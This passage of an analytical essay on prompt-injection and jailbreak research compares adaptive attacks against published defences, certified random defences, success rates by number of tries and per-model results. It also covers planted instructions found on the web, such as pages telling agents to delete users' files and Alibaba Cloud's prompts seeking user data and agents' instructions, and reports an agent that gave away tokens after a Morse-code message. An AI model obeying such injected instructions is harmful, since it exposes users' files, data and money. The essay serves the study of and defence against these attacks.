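
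They concede that this could widen the gap between research and real threats. Real attackers have to get past filters and account monitoring as well as the model. People have also found simple jailbreaks that automated attacks missed, such as putting a request in the past tense. Another objection is that a small problem may be out of date before anyone solves it.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* shows what researchers can learn from a narrow problem. Its attacker has full access to the model and its defences, and adds text to 50 harmful requests. Four defences that involve no randomness failed almost completely on three small open models. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and defence, the model refused none of the requests, and in the other it refused 2%.

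Defences that randomly alter the input did much better, with refusal rates between 62% and 88%. But the researchers distrust these figures, because randomness may only have made successful attacks harder to find. So they also calculated what certain random defences can guarantee.

A simplified version of the calculation goes as follows. Suppose a harmfulness detector reads many copies of a request, each with every token hidden independently with probability 0.9, and flags 95% of the copies. If an attacker replaces d tokens, all the replacements are hidden in a share 0.9^d of the copies, and the detector's answer on those can't change. The share of flagged copies is therefore at least

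0.95 − (1 − 0.9^d)

With five replacements this is about 54%, so a detector that requires a majority is still guaranteed to flag the request. With six it falls to about 48%, and detection is no longer guaranteed.

The actual guarantees were of similar size. A detector based on GPT-4o could withstand an average of 2.02 replaced tokens anywhere in a request. One based on Llama-3-8B could withstand 6.41 when the attacker could change only a section added at the end. Like the guarantees for images, these don't cover changes beyond the limit.

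### Whether attackers compute gradients now

Apruzzese and colleagues' claim that real attackers don't compute gradients dates from before the spread of chatbots. Researchers who attack language models have also begun to move away from gradients. In the worst-case study, the attack succeeded 88.0% of the time after 100 steps when it simply tried different tokens. When it used gradients to choose the tokens, it succeeded 42.7% of the time on average, and results across three runs ranged from 4% to 82%.

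Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had reported success rates near zero for attackers. The new attacks adapted to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In three cases, a program that used a language model to propose and improve attacks had these results:

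| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed, known attacks | Success of the adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

A gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time against a jailbreak defence called RPO, almost as often as an attack that learned by trial and error (98%). But *The Attacker Moves Second* calls gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommends the other methods.

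The study also included a competition with more than 500 people. On a selected set of cases, the search program succeeded in 69%, while at least one participant succeeded in every case. Even if each of 500 people had only an independent 1% chance of solving a case, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. The result is therefore good evidence that people can find attacks the program misses, but not that a typical person attacks better than the program.

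The researchers also deliberately gave the attacker ample computing power, which real attackers may lack, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail. They still think filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, who may be the majority.

AI agents may be gaining some of the advantage that human attackers have had. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes groups of agents that try attacks and share their results on a leaderboard. Agents built on Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's strongest models, were better than the other agents at rewording an attack without arousing suspicion. They also turned to the leaderboard more often after running out of prepared ideas.

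Anyone with an open model can still use gradients to prepare attacks, and these can transfer to other models. Schwinn and colleagues note that such attacks worked on large commercial models in 2023, though some developers updated their models soon afterwards. The claim about real attackers still seems to be true, but it is less reassuring than it was for phishing. Optimising an attack used to require mathematical skill and access to the model's internals. An attacker can now do it by having one language model rewrite messages to another, and the result may look as if a person wrote it.

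### One try or two hundred

A success rate for prompt injection means little without the number of tries. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a 2025 competition in which participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded over 62,000 times, or in about 3.4% of attempts. Yet when the organisers reran a selection of the attacks, ten tries were enough to produce nearly every forbidden behaviour in most models.

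Dziemian and colleagues' later competition had a similar overall success rate, with 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts. Rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike most real attackers, participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The researchers call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to a single message, not an estimate of how often attacks happen.

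The successful attacks may also be less varied than their number suggests. The organisers removed exact copies, but an attack with one changed word would still count as new. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection can consist of one attack repeated, and that training on more attacks left some agents easier to hijack.

The same model can have very different attack success rates in different tests. The 0.5% rate for Opus 4.5 covers all participants' attempts, weak and strong. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for "very strong" attacks, which succeeded 4.7% of the time in one try, 33.6% in ten and 63% in 100. If each try had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be about 38% for ten tries and over 99% for 100. The actual rates are lower, probably because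 some situations are much harder to attack than others. Extrapolating from the single-try rate as if tries were independent would therefore overstate the risk from a persistent attacker.

The agent's task also affects how often attacks succeed. According to VentureBeat, 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

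Results for later models are much better. These come from VentureBeat, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) and the study of agent swarms:

| Model | Test | Tries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent without safeguards | 1 | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent with safeguards | 1 | 0.5% |
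| Claude Opus 4.8 | General test by the security company Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent in Anthropic's own software | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks from OpenAI's automated attacker | 1 | About 0.05% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Attacks by the strongest AI agents | 150 | About 13% |

The study's results imply the last figure and also put the success rate against the weaker Gemini 3.6 Flash at about 97%. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. OpenAI describes the model's successor, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust to prompt injection.

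The two results for Opus 4.8's browser agent support the view that layers around a model can matter more than the model.

The zero for Opus 5 is impressive but doesn't rule out failures. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real ones, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The tests also used particular attackers, and many of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* had near-zero attack success rates until someone designed an attack for them. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

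Repeated tests with new attacks partly address this problem. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan ran its public competition six times between late 2025 and August 2026, and a later contest offered rewards for attacks on agents in the software that customers use.

### Attempts and harm outside the laboratory

Google looked for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. According to SecurityWeek, Google searched for known patterns, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false matches. It found that many matches were research papers or articles explaining prompt injection.

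The genuine cases included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search engine optimisation and helpful guidance. Some were malicious. Some sites contained instructions for agents to delete all the files on the user's computer, but Google thought the attacks it examined were unlikely to work. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes the company as saying that most came from individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or joking, and that they didn't use the advanced methods in recent research.

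The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the percentage alone doesn't show how many pages were involved. The scan left out social media and could find only patterns that Google already knew. Most importantly, it counted planted text without measuring whether any agents obeyed it.

A separate investigation by the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which its researchers took as a sign of organised tools. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. By August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents, which is evidence of intent and goes beyond pranks.

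Much of the news about broken AI agents still concerns attacks by researchers. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four teams that defeated agents in different ways within ten days in July. These were demonstrations, as are most of the agent cases in MITRE's catalogue.

At least one established company has used prompt injection. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for data on the user's computer and for the agents' operating instructions. The company said this was meant to prevent abuse and that it would stop. A threat model that listed only criminals would have left this company out. The case shows that Alibaba Cloud tried to obtain private data, but not that any agents handed it over.

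Claims about jailbreaks need the same care. After a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some of the outputs hadn't come from the model and that the rest contained only general information that was already public, according to SecurityWeek. The company also reviewed recent use more widely and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain dangerous content. Anthropic has an interest in reaching these conclusions, but it also has usage records that outsiders lack.

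Reported harm is much rarer than reported attempts. The clearest case of harm is the trading bot that reportedly gave away digital tokens after receiving a message in Morse code. Successful prompt injections may also go unnoticed, since a well-made one leaves the user with a normal-looking answer. An agent's log of its actions could reveal the attack, but Dziemian and colleagues think these logs are too long and complex for people to check effectively.
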